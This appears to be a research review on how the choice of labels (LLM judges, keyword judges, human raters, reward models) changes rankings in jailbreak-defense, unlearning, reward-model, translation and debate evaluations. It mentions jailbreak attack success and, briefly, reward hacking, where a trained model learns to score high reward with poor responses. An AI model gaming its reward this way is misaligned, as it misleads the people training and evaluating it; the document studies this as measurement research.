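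Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, also recognized harmful requests well, but it performed at chance when predicting whether an attack succeeded (AUROC 0.51). Automated judges supplied the success labels, though the reversal persisted when the researchers required the judges to agree. A developer who wants to block every harmful request needs different labels from one who wants to catch the attacks that get past the model's own refusals.

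Some test requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "political activities" prompts from a large jailbreak study, which treated compliance with any of them as a policy violation. They found that compliance would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven and clearly be allowed for two. Another prompt in the study asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A defense that makes a model refuse such questions lowers the attack success rate but makes the model less useful.

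### Six judges on the same defenses

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, compare defenses under different judges unusually thoroughly. They trained models to state, before replying, whether they would comply or refuse, and compared this method with six other trained defenses on harmful multi-turn conversations. Six judges scored the replies.

For every pair of judges, the correlation between their yes-or-no labels (φ) was positive but only moderate on 3,738 conversations with one of the defended models. The table shows the percentage of responses labeled safe, averaged over five test sets, for three defenses of Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning here means training on examples of safe replies, and X-Boundary changes the model's internal representations of harmful content. The last column shows the version of Ma and colleagues' defense that they trained without a judge.

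| Judge | Fine-tuning | X-Boundary | Ma and colleagues' defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9 | 86.3 | 90.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77.8 | 86.4 | 90.2 |
| StrongReject | 74.1 | 85.0 | 88.0 |
| HarmBench | 77.3 | 85.1 | 92.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 88.8 | 78.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72.2 | 59.6 | 92.9 |

X-Boundary beats fine-tuning by 8 to 11 points under four judges and loses by 10 to 13 points under the other two, which are both guard models (classifiers built to moderate content). These gaps are much larger than the sampling error, which is between one and two points for each average under GPT-5-mini. Some defenses that alter internal representations make a model produce incoherent text instead of a refusal, and guard models may label such text differently from the other judges, though the paper does not test this explanation.

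Ma and colleagues' defense beats both alternatives under every judge, and its average is higher than those of all six competing defenses under every judge, both on Llama and on a second model, Qwen3 8B. The choice of judge changes the order of the other defenses but not the winner. A second version of the defense also did well, but the researchers trained it with the HarmBench classifier as its reward, so its HarmBench score is not an independent test.

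The gains came with more refusals of harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts that can sound dangerous, the version in the table raised Llama's refusal rate from 10.0% to 20.4%.

### When different judges give similar rankings

The best evidence for stable rankings comes from Helm and colleagues, who scored 79 models with both their keyword judge and GPT-4o-mini. The average attack success rate was 51.3% under the keyword judge and 22.6% under GPT-4o-mini, but the two rankings of the models had a Spearman correlation of 0.87.

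The average absolute gap between a model's two rates was 28.8 points, almost the same as the 28.7-point gap between the overall averages. The keyword judge's rate must therefore have been higher for nearly every model, and a bias that is similar across models largely cancels out when they are compared with each other.

Similar rankings are therefore most likely when the models' true rates are far apart and the judge makes similar errors on all of them. They are less likely among a few close competitors, or when one model refuses in an unusual style. Even with a correlation of 0.87, about one pair of models in six changes order if the rates are roughly normally distributed (a Kendall's τ of about 0.68).

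The same paper also tests a defense that adds an example of a refused harmful request to the start of each prompt. In this test, the size of the effects depended more on the judge. Helm and colleagues selected the best example for some models, then tried it on others. They compared two sources for the borrowed example: the model with the most similar behavior and a model from the same provider.

| Measured reduction in attack success | Keyword judge | LLM judge |
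|---|---|---|
| Example from the most similar model | 32.7 points | 22.1 points |
| Example from the same provider | 28.6 points | 21.2 points |
| Difference | 4.1 points | 0.9 points |

The ranking stayed the same, but the first method's advantage shrank by more than three-quarters. The reductions also suggest that the keyword judge's error rates changed with the defense. If the LLM judge is right and the keyword judge's error rates had stayed constant, the keyword judge would have measured a smaller reduction than the LLM judge, but it measured a larger one.

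This is probably because an example refusal encourages models to refuse in stock phrases, which the keyword judge can recognize. Helm and colleagues also added an example to their pool only if the keyword judge labeled it a refusal. The pattern was similar on harmless prompts when models used their own best examples, with measured compliance falling by 32 points under the keyword judge and by 21 under the LLM judge. Part of the improvement measured by the keyword judge therefore probably reflects a change in wording.

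### Unlearning and word overlap

Researchers test unlearning by asking the model about what it was supposed to forget. Many benchmarks compare its answers with the original facts using ROUGE-L and treat low word overlap as successful forgetting. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) describes two ways this can fail. The model can reveal the forgotten fact in different words, or it can produce garbled text, which scores well although the model has become unusable. The first error favors unlearning methods that only change the model's wording, and the second favors methods that break its fluency.

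*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller et al., 2025) reports that replacing ROUGE with an LLM judge changed both the gaps between unlearning methods and their ranking on RWKU, a benchmark for removing real-world knowledge. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled each model answer as correct or incorrect, given the question and the correct answer. On 360 questions, its labels matched human judgments far better than ROUGE-L did. Singh and colleagues had a stake in the comparison because they also proposed one of the methods, which trains a model to reply "No idea".

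Their results also depended on how many ways they asked each question. Under their strictest rule, a fact counts as forgotten only if the model does not give it in response to any paraphrase, including versions preceded by unrelated questions and answers. On their own dataset, this rule raised the measured share of facts that models still knew after unlearning by as much as 43%, compared with asking each question once.

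Other unlearning studies found less sensitivity to the label source. In *SEPS* (2025), ROUGE and LLM judge scores had correlations of at least 0.97 on three summary measures, although methods with similar scores could still swap ranks. *GRACE* (2026) used three LLM judges from different developers, and all of them rated its method above a competitor on five of six measures. The result is therefore less dependent on any one LLM, but this does not test whether ROUGE would have ranked the same method higher.

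## Reward models ranked by preferences, correct answers and training results

A reward model scores each response with a single number. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses in which a person or an LLM has marked the better one. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that response 1 is the preferred one depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

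A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of three points means 95%.

Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks one. The language model does not change. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

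Researchers rank reward models by how often they agree with preference labels or with verifiable checks, or by the quality of a language model trained or selected with them. The last measure involves two sets of labels, one from the reward model for training and one from another source for grading the result.

### Human votes and correct answers

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied all three measures to the same reward models. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts, one of which contains 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models. The votes cover 20 models and more than 121 languages.

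The correctness part uses five existing question sets on general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and following instructions. Four language models each answered up to 500 randomly chosen questions from each set, 32 times per question, and a verifiable check marked each answer right or wrong. Frick and colleagues dropped most questions that a model almost always or almost never got right. They then paired correct answers with incorrect ones from the same model, so a reward model could not succeed by recognizing the stronger model's style.

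Nine of the reward models were also tested by running the full training process. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response a reward model ranked highest was paired with a lower-ranked one, which served as the rejected response. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on such pairs, then produced nine new models. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared these models and three others without this training, not knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

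| Reward model | Agreement with votes | Accuracy on correct answers | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
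| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |

Athene 70B leads on every measure, but the order below it depends on the labels. OffsetBias ranks second of the nine reward models on correct answers but eighth on human votes. Of the 36 possible pairs, the two sets of labels put 11 in opposite orders and tie on three.

Response length accounts for some of the disagreement. The benchmark includes a baseline named NaiveVerbosityModel, which seems to prefer the longer response, since it agreed with only 6% of the votes that a shorter response won. Its agreement across all votes was 59.8%, higher than that of five of the 13 real reward models, including OffsetBias. On correct answers it scored 46%, worse than guessing. Favoring long responses therefore raises a reward model's score on the votes but not on the verifiable checks. OffsetBias's developers trained it on data meant to remove such biases,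 which may be why its two ranks differ so much.

### Which measure predicted the training results

Frick and colleagues conclude that agreement with human votes was the best predictor of the Arena scores, with a correlation of 0.77. Its advantage over accuracy on correct answers is small. In the table, agreement with votes puts 27 of the 36 pairs of reward models in the same order as the Arena scores and eight in the opposite order. Accuracy puts 22 in the same order and 10 in the opposite order, with the rest tied. The correlations with the Arena scores are about 0.71 for agreement with votes and 0.66 for accuracy, and nine reward models are too few to distinguish values that close.

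The comparison also favored votes as a predictor, because visitors to the same site voted on the trained models. If visitors like long or well-formatted answers, that taste affects both the prediction and the outcome. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with human votes fell slightly and those with correctness did not change.

A reward model's performance in its weakest areas predicted the Arena scores better than its average did. Scoring each reward model by a result near its lowest across categories such as mathematics and coding raised the correlation with the Arena scores to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit any area where the reward model judges badly. RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the results for these nine reward models, all of which scored well on it.

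The Arena scores are uncertain by about plus or minus ten points. The untrained Llama model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models led to no measurable change. The experiment also covers only one language model and one training method, DPO. DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, while other methods keep generating new ones, which gives the model more chances to find the reward model's mistakes.

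### RewardBench 2 and two uses of a reward model

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the first version, partly because the format changed. In the first version, reward models had to pick the better of two responses, and in the new one they usually have to pick the best of four. A reward model that scores the correct response above any one wrong response 90% of the time would score it above all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent, a 17-point drop even if no single comparison were harder. In practice its errors would overlap, so the format alone would lower its score by less.

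The overall score averages six domains with different label sources:

- **Factuality:** GPT-4o labels responses as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet has to agree on the best of the four.
- **Precise instructions:** a program checks a rule such as "Answer without the letter u".
- **Mathematics:** the most common answer from a group of models serves as the key, and the researchers checked every item by hand.
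- **Safety:** GPT-4o applies a rubric, again with a manual check of every item.
- **Focus:** the wrong responses answer a slightly altered version of the question, so the label follows from how the researchers made them.
- **Ties:** the researchers wrote questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model should score all of them above every wrong answer without strongly preferring one.

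Malik and colleagues then compared the scores with practical results. For best-of-N selection, the model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each question in seven other tests, and each of 113 reward models picked one. Across the reward models, the average quality of the picks correlated with the RewardBench 2 score at 0.87.

The reward models ranked in a different order when they were used for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested the results on nine tasks. Before this training, the model scored 54.1. The table shows four of the 17 reward models.

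| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tulu, strong | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on Tulu, middling | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately poor | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The three reward models built on Llama Instruct took the top three places both on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-16 selection, but models trained with them using PPO scored only 54.5 to 56.4. With suitable training prompts, the nine decent reward models built on Tulu all led to PPO scores between 59.5 and 60.7, although their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. RewardBench 2 scores were useful for ruling out a very bad reward model for PPO, but not for ranking the good ones.

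The difference seems to come from how well the reward model matches the model in training. Results also dropped, though less sharply, when a reward model built on Tulu had been trained on prompts unlike those in the PPO run. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with four other sets of benchmark scores, including both parts of Frick's, so it does not come from one choice of labels. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a top-ranked reward model to their own language model instead of using that reward model itself.

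### Why a more accurate reward model can train more slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why accuracy matters more for selection than for training. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them, because it makes a response more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. If every response that the language model is likely to write gets nearly the same reward, training barely changes the model.

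The relevant quantity is the reward variance, computed over responses *y* and *y′* that the language model might write to the same prompt:

reward variance = ½ × average of (*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*))²

A hypothetical prompt with four possible responses shows how it can diverge from accuracy.

| Response | Probability | True quality | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
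| Fair | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| Poor | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Gibberish | almost 0 | −1.0 | −1.00 | −1.0 |

Reward model 1 orders all six pairs correctly. Reward model 2 gets one wrong, scoring the poor response above the fair one. But reward model 1 uses nearly its whole range to separate gibberish from everything else, and the language model almost never writes gibberish. The average reward under reward model 1 is 0.508, so the good response is only 0.012 above average. Under reward model 2, the average is 0.28 and the good response is 0.72 above it. Training with reward model 2 therefore initially pushes the language model toward the good response 60 times as hard.

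Razin and colleagues prove three results about this effect:

- The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to (reward variance)^(−1/3). Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result holds for true quality as well as for the reward used in training.
- A perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow at improving true quality, while one that gets almost every pair wrong can be fast. The proof uses an inaccurate reward model that gives a high score to one good response and ranks the rest badly.
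- The better of two reward models can depend on the language model. If one language model never writes the responses that a reward model separates well, the variance is low, but another language model may write them often.

The last result could explain why Malik's Llama-based reward models did so poorly in PPO, though nobody measured their reward variance. It doesn't apply to best-of-N selection, which uses only the top-ranked response, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there.

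The proofs assume exact calculations that real training can only approximate, and the second and third also assume a simplified language model that stores a separate number for every possible response. Razin and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models, including one made by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order. This perfectly accurate reward model raised true quality significantly more slowly than reward models with 59% to 66% accuracy on the language model's own responses. After one pass through the data, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy. The reward model with the compressed scores contributes to the negative correlation, and they note that the relationship differs for other sets of reward models. An average of variance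 and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain (0.94).

Accuracy still matters, especially in longer training. A language model can learn to get high reward for responses that are not good. This is called reward hacking, and it is more likely when the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment with published reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own reward but not the largest rise in true quality, because it was inaccurate.

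A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on which responses it is tested on. One reward model in the first experiment was 76% accurate on responses from a standard dataset but only 59% accurate on responses written by Pythia. A benchmark built from other models' responses would have made it look much better at judging Pythia's responses than it was.

"True quality" in these experiments means the score from ArmoRM, which agreed with only 60.6% of the human votes in Frick's benchmark. The experiments test whether the theory describes training correctly, but they do not show which reward model would produce responses that people prefer.

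### When related models set the answers

An evaluation is circular when researchers use an LLM judge's labels to rank that judge or methods related to it, because shared tendencies then count as accuracy. For example, Chen and colleagues built hallucination detectors on their judge's own prompt, and these detectors lost most or all of their lead under human labels.

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) asks reward models to compare long research reports written by AI agents, in 331 groups of two, three or four. Because the reports are expensive for people to grade, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini scored them using detailed rubrics for each question, and the scores determined which report should win. The 19 models under test did not see the rubrics. LLMs that received the competing reports together and compared them took the first seven places, with averages from 64% to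 79%. The best conventional reward model averaged 64%.

Liu and colleagues offer three defenses against the charge that LLM labels favored LLMs. The first is that they tested neither main judge, and that GPT-4.1 was the only tested model involved in the labeling, at an early stage. But they did test relatives of the judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, came first overall. Kimi K2 Thinking helped decide which comparisons to keep, and its sibling Kimi K2 Instruct came fourth. On pairs of reports, the top three were GPT-4.1 (91.9%), Kimi K2 Instruct (87.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (81.9%), all of which were either involved in the labeling or related to a model that was. The pattern is not uniform. GPT-4.1 fell to 60.1% at picking the best of three, behind several conventional reward models, and two Qwen models with no apparent connection to the labeling scored about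 81% on pairs.

The second defense is human verification. Three annotators who had doctorates or were studying for them ranked the reports using the same rubrics. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. Liu and colleagues discarded cases without a consensus and cases where the human assessment completely contradicted the LLM label. This should remove many wrong labels, but it can also bias the ranking.

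Suppose a judge mislabels 20 of 100 comparisons, a related model makes the same 20 mistakes, and a conventional reward model makes mistakes on 20 other comparisons. Both models are 80% accurate. If annotators discard the 20 mislabeled comparisons, the related model is right on all 80 that remain, while the conventional model is right on 60, or 75%. The related model now leads by 25 points, even though every remaining label is correct. If annotators had corrected the 20 labels instead, both models would have scored 80%.

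The third defense is that conventional reward models, which have little in common with the judges, kept a consistent order across groups of two, three and four. But a bias toward LLMs could raise every LLM's score without changing the order among conventional reward models, so this defense does not address the disputed comparison between the two types.

The defenses do not show how large any bias is, but other evidence suggests that the labels reflect more than the shared taste of LLMs. Liu and colleagues examined 52 wrong verdicts and found that the most common cause (63.5%) was the LLM under test using criteria outside the rubric. The judges' rubrics therefore led to different verdicts from those that LLMs reach on their own.

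The LLMs' lead also depended on how they judged the reports. When each LLM scored one report at a time, as conventional reward models do, accuracy on pairs fell by an average of 24.8 points. Qwen3 Instruct dropped from 81% to 52.5%, below most of the conventional reward models. Ties were common because the LLMs gave so many reports a score of 80 or 85.

RewardBench 2 has a milder form of circularity, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped confirm its factuality labels and was then scored on them. It got 73.3%, well behind Claude Opus 4 at 82.7%, so helping with the labeling evidently does not guarantee a high score.

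A less visible overlap can occur when the same model labels both the training data and the test questions. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two datasets, one of them made up of GPT-4o's preferences. On the factuality questions, which GPT-4o also labeled, reward models trained on that dataset beat those trained on the other by 8 to 13 points for all five base models. On mathematics, where people checked every item, neither dataset was consistently better. The GPT-4o dataset may teach more about factual accuracy, but a reward model could also score higher by learning GPT-4o's errors.

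### Rankings that mostly held

In one of the best-known cases of a stable ranking, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven methods and models under feedback from people and under feedback simulated by LLMs, which cost a small fraction as much. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, which for eleven untied items means that two pairs of neighbors traded places.

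For the methods that the researchers trained themselves, the simulated version used LLM preferences for both training and evaluation, while the human version used human preferences for both. The high correlation supports using simulated feedback to try out training methods cheaply, but it does not establish that LLM labels are equally good for training and for evaluation.

In Frick's later data, which allow a check on evaluation alone, a group of LLM judges agreed with only 68.6% of individual human votes. But their ranking of the 20 language models had a Kendall's τ of 0.87 with the human ranking, so the two rankings ordered only 12 of the 190 pairs differently. Each model's rank depends on an average over many comparisons, so disagreements that don't consistently favor one model tend to cancel out.

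Across the nine reward models in the training experiment, Frick and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a reward model ranked language models and how well it trained one. Skywork Gemma 27B reproduced the human ranking of the 20 language models better than any other reward model in the benchmark (τ = 0.84), although it had the lowest agreement with individual votes (56.6%). The language model trained with it scored no higher than the untrained one. Training depends on the reward model's individual comparisons, and averaging over models hides the errors in them.

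Benchmarks with different label sources can agree on which reward models are very poor but agree much less on the order of the usable ones. Across Malik's 17 reward models, scores on Frick's human votes had a correlation of 0.93 with scores on Frick's correct answers and 0.89 with scores on RewardBench 2. Three of the 17 were very poor models that Malik and colleagues had included as controls. Without those three, the published scores give correlations of about 0.63 and 0.46.

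## Differences among human raters

Many of the comparisons so far use human labels to decide which automatic label source is right. But people disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier answers, so human labels can also change a ranking. The labels depend on who the raters are, what instructions they get, whether they must pick a single answer, and how researchers combine their votes.

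### Professional and crowd raters

Machine translation provides a clear test of the first factor. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers and professional translators score the same translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The translations came from WMT, an annual competition, and included both human and machine ones. A second group of professionals marked every error instead of giving an overall score. The table shows how seven of the ten Chinese–English entries ranked.

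| Entry | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human translation B | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| WeChat | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| THUNLP | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepMind | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Online-B | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The crowd ranked a machine translation first, while both groups of professionals ranked the two human translations above every machine translation. On the shared scale, the crowd and the professionals ranked 17 of the 45 pairs of entries in opposite orders. For English–German, they did so for only three of 45.

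Some of the Chinese–English reordering may be noise. The crowd's averages all fell between 4.83 and 5.11, so small changes could move an entry several places. Each passage also received only one crowd rating, compared with three professional ones.

Freitag and colleagues think that crowdworkers also have a consistent preference for literal translations, which are easier to check. One English–German entry was a human translation that linguists had reworded as heavily as they could. Professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation, and the crowd ranked it fifth. WMT's raters, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked it last, so the problem is not limited to crowdworkers.

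Researchers judge automatic translation metrics by how well they match human scores. When Freitag and colleagues replaced WMT's ratings with the professionals' error-based scores, the order of the metrics also changed completely. Most metrics matched the professionals' ranking of the translation systems better than WMT's human ratings did. A cheap automatic score can therefore be a better source of labels than people who lack the relevant skill.

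### Instructions and context

The two groups of professionals had different members and different instructions. In the group that marked errors, a translation usually lost one point for a minor error, five for a major one, and 25 for a hopelessly garbled passage. Yet the groups' rankings were almost identical. For English–German, two adjacent entries swapped places, and for Chinese–English the only difference was a tie.

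Agreement on individual passages was much lower, with a Kendall's τ of about 0.5, but the disagreements mostly canceled out in each system's average. With skilled raters and fairly clear task standards, the exact form of the question had little effect on the ranking. Instructions matter more when they change the definition of the behavior, as with the judges that labeled acknowledged hints.

The text raters are shown also limits which errors they can catch. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that raters who see sentences in isolation cannot detect errors that are apparent only from the surrounding text. In WMT's Chinese–English evaluation, crowdworkers compared each translation with a reference translation instead of the Chinese original. Their ranking correlated negatively with the professionals' error-based ranking, though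 the two evaluations also differed in their raters, scale and choice of documents.

### When more than one answer is reasonable

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether the rater would also have accepted the other answer. Suppose ten people decide whether a comment is toxic, and four choose "yes". All ten may be sure of their answers, or all ten may find both answers reasonable and choose one only because the form requires it. A moderator who wants to remove anything that most people could reasonably call toxic should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second, but the votes are the same in both.

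In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove that forced choices aren't enough to determine how many raters would have accepted both answers, unless the instructions specify what to do in such cases. They then examine how this affects the choice of an LLM judge. Developers usually pick the judge that agrees best with people's forced choices. The alternative is to consider all the answers that a person or judge finds reasonable, called a response set, and pick the judge whose sets best match the human ones.

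On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges under forced choice, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Under response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions to allow or remove comments were 30% less consistent with human decisions. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers 11 tasks and nine LLMs, puts the largest loss from forced choice at 31%.

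The rankings diverge because LLM judges and people resolve unclear cases differently. For example, when LLMs rated a summary "not fluent", some would also have accepted "fluent" about 10% of the time, and others about 53%. A judge and a person can therefore accept the same two answers but appear to disagree because they pick different ones.

Guerdan and colleagues derived response sets from existing forced choices rather than collecting them from people. They assumed a range of rates at which people who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, based on the rates they measured in LLMs. The experiment shows that forced choice can lead developers to choose a much worse judge, but not how often this happens. On one language task, the usual agreement statistic and the practical measure led to the same choice of judge.

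A simple remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it when both answers are reasonable. If researchers have already collected forced choices, they can ask for both kinds of rating on a small subset of items. In the experiments, 100 such items were enough to select judges almost as good as those chosen with complete information.

### Combining votes

The six professionals who marked Chinese–English errors differed in strictness, with average penalties ranging from 3.50 to 6.27 points. This did not favor any system, because each professional scored all ten entries on the same documents. In WMT's own evaluation, the rated documents differed between systems, so a strict rater could lower one system's average more than another's.

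WMT therefore also publishes scores standardized for each rater. In the Chinese–English results, DeepMind's system ranked first on raw averages but sixth on standardized ones, where VolcTrans ranked first. The two systems' raw averages were only half a point apart on a 100-point scale, so neither order is certain.

A majority vote hides how many raters disagreed with it. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measured how this affects a classifier's score. In their main dataset, four to ten people judged whether each of 1.8 million online comments was toxic. Some of the disagreement is noise, since people may answer differently when they see the same comment again. If a rater departs from their usual answer with probability *p*, two of their answers to the same comment will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). On comments that split raters roughly six to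 four, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a *p* of about 0.18.

With this estimate, researchers can remove the noise from the vote. If a share *q* of raters would usually call a comment toxic, the expected share of toxic votes is *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*. A 60% vote then implies that *q* is about 65%. A classifier that calls the comment toxic agrees with the majority but contradicts the usual opinion of about 35% of raters.

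The best published classifier at the time had an AUROC of 0.95 against the majority labels. Even a perfect predictor of the majority label would score only 0.73 against individual raters' usual opinions. When Gordon and colleagues made the same change in scoring for a real model, its score fell from 0.973 to 0.726. These lower scores depend on how researchers estimate the noise in raters' labels, and a second method raised the perfect predictor's score to 0.81. On a task with clearer answers, identifying a word's meaning in a sentence, a perfect predictor of the majority label still had 99.7% accuracy against individual raters' usual opinions.

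Gordon and colleagues found that scores dropped when they used individual opinions, but they did not rank competing classifiers. Using individual opinions can also change the ranking, because a mistake on a contested comment lowers the score less than a mistake on a unanimous one. In a hypothetical test, 50 comments have unanimous votes and 50 have 60–40 splits. Classifier A gets 10 of the split comments wrong, and classifier B gets six of the unanimous ones wrong. B matches the majority vote more often (94% to 90%), but A matches more of the individual votes (78% to 74%).

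| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against majority labels | 90% | 94% |
| Agreement with individual raters | 78% | 74% |

Researchers can also exclude some raters before combining the votes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who gave conflicting ratings to nearly identical content. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 out of 100 for harm, but rated a reworded version 0. Less consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. In an analysis of the small rater groups typical of preference data, removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

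Random inattention alone does not explain why the inconsistent raters were more lenient. The inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and demographic and psychological traits barely predicted them. But the consistency measure may favor strict raters. Someone who rates every dangerous request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent raters could remove people who legitimately hold milder views.

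Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce better reward models. The 18.6% figure also does not show that safety interventions would rank differently, since the relabeled responses could be spread evenly across the interventions.

How votes are combined matters little when raters nearly agree. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and the correlation between two raters averaged 0.967 and was never below 0.939. A single rater would therefore have ranked the answers much as the whole group did. However, the answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Many of them were probably obviously bad, and people may agree less about answers from a capable model.

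Tiwari's results also show why consistency is a poor test of accuracy. One LLM judge, Llama 3 8B, gave the same score in all three attempts for 97.3% of answers, but its scores correlated with the human average at only 0.275.

### What raters are for

Whether a minority opinion is an error depends on why researchers asked for opinions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the judgment of a system's designers to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

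| Role | Suitable raters | Meaning of disagreement | Combining votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who can reproduce the designers' decisions | Someone has departed from the designers' view | Majority vote, which the designers may overrule |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Someone is wrong | Majority vote is often reasonable |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | The community is divided | Keep the percentages |
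| Authority to decide | A random or representative sample | People want different outcomes | A fair procedure, such as majority rule |

The case for majority voting on facts depends on raters usually being right and making independent mistakes. If each rater is right 77% of the time, like the trained annotators who labeled the long documents in TRIVIA+, a majority of five is right 92% of the time. But if the question misleads most people and each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time. Adding crowdworkers who share a preference for literal translations could therefore make the labels worse.

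Agreement statistics such as Cohen's κ are useful when raters are trying to match the designers' view or a fact, but unsuitable when raters represent a divided public, because a low κ may accurately reflect that division. Removing dissenting raters is reasonable if their job is to apply a company's policy, but it undermines a sample meant to represent the public. Ghafouri and colleagues would add that some ratings express no real preference, so there is no opinion to represent.

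The authority role is the most contentious. One objection is that developers hire the raters and write their instructions, so the raters cannot have independent authority over the developers. Coyne replies that governments also create agencies to supervise the government, and that a developer can delegate a decision in the same way. But a single rater has no such authority, which requires a representative group and a developer who agrees to be bound by the group's decisions. Developers rarely make that agreement explicit.

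The roles also suggest how to choose between classifiers A and B in the example. A site that has committed to following majority decisions should prefer B, while one that wants its decisions to match the views of as many individual users as possible should prefer A. Coyne recommends splitting a rating task into dimensions, such as factual accuracy and offensiveness, and choosing the raters and voting rule for each.

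### Debate and consultancy

In tests of debate, the judge is part of the method, and the labels are known answers. Replacing an LLM judge with a person therefore changes the method being tested but not the labels. LLM judges are an inexpensive substitute for the people who might eventually supervise AI systems, so it matters whether results obtained with them also hold with human judges.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about science fiction stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The models could read the story, but the judge could see only the arguments and any quotations, which a tool checked against the text. In debate, two copies of the same model argued for three rounds. In consultancy, one model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, while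 the judge asked it questions. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

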